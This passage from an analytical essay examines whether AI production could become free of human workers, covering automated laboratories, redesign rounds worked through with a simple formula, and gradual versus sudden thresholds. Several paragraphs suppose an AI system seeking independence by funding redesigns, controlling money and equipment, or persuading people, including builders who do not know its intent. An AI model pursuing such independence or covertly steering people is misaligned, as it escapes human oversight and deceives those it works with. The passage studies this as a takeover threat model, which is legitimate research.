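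Cotra expects AI systems to learn from experts and from trial and error, and Bai and colleagues offer some support for this. Their system was too slow when it reasoned about every movement, so once it found a method that worked, it wrote it as a program, including what to do if a sensor gave an unexpected reading. Other laboratories could copy and adapt such a program, which they can't do with a technician's experience. But the system could learn only from what it could detect. On another platform, an operator had to help it work out how far to lower a needle, because the cameras did not show the depth. The system also could not tell when some devices had failed, because they did not report an error.

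Lee also expects companies to keep people for the last 1% of a job, because that is cheaper than using a robot that does everything. If they then expanded production 100-fold, they would need as many people as before. The automated laboratories already work this way, with staff loading the supplies. That task is easy for people, so the laboratories' owners have little reason to redesign it.

A company that employs people for a task doesn't necessarily need them. It may keep somebody to carry parts because a robot would take ten times as long. If that person disappeared, a slow robot could be enough for an AI population to survive, provided the company already owned one. An AI system that wanted independence would also have a reason to pay for redesigns that companies consider unprofitable. It would need to control enough money and equipment to carry them out, or persuade people that the redesigns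 served their interests.

### New recipes create new work

Past examples give little reason to expect that new recipes will bring no hard human tasks. The integrated circuit led to chip factories that people still have to maintain, and leaching made uranium mines more dependent on acid plants. Designers often discover the new work only after they start, as Ginkgo's staff did when ingredients came out of solution.

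This may not be fatal, because engineers can redesign the new tasks too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the production of AI involves 20 tasks that machines cannot do, and that each redesign eliminates one and creates an average of *m* new ones that are just as hard. If *m* is less than 1, the expected number of redesigns is:

*20 ÷ (1 − m)*

| New hard tasks per redesign (*m*) | Redesigns needed, on average |
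|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The argument can therefore still hold if new recipes bring some hard tasks, as long as they bring fewer than they remove. But the process takes several rounds. If *m* is 0.5, engineers who start with 20 hard tasks can expect to have ten after the first round, five after the second and fewer than one only after the fifth. If each round took three years, from the first design to a working plant, the five rounds would take 15 years.

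Nobody has measured *m*. The 1899 survey found many more new tasks than abandoned ones, but manufacturers could hire people for all of them and had no reason to avoid tasks that were hard for machines. Engineers who set out to eliminate human work might do better, particularly if AI helped them find problems in simulation. They would be designing for machines from the start, as Ginkgo did with its carts. But the hard tasks that remain may be hard for reasons that would also apply to the new recipe. For example, a different kind of chip factory would still contain expensive equipment that breaks.

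### A lower threshold need not be a sudden one

Even if redesign lowers the level of ability that machines need to do without people, they may still reach that level gradually. A lower threshold is easy to confuse with a sudden change because one redesign can eliminate many tasks at once, as the shipping container did on the docks.

Suppose AI production needs 5,000 people, of whom 4,000 maintain equipment that a new type of factory would not use. While companies build the new factories, production still needs all 5,000. Once those factories can supply everything, it needs only 1,000. Somebody who tracked only the number of indispensable people, as Cotra proposes, would see no change for years and then a fall of 80%. A map of the AI production stack would give earlier warning if it included the plants that companies were building or had ordered.

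Construction of this kind takes time even when the technology works. Waymo, for example, has working self-driving cars, but Lee thinks it still needs years before most taxis are driverless, because it has to build factories and get approval from regulators. New chip factories, mines and power stations also need land, permits, specialised equipment and thousands of construction workers. All this would be difficult to hide, although the builders might not know that an AI system intended the facilities to make people unnecessary.

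Some redesigns would be quicker and harder to see. A better compression method can reduce the need for memory chips as soon as data centres install it. The biological route that Cotra mentions might also need much less construction, because self-copying machines would not need a factory to multiply. A sudden end to dependence on people is therefore most plausible with a technology that nobody has yet shown to be possible.
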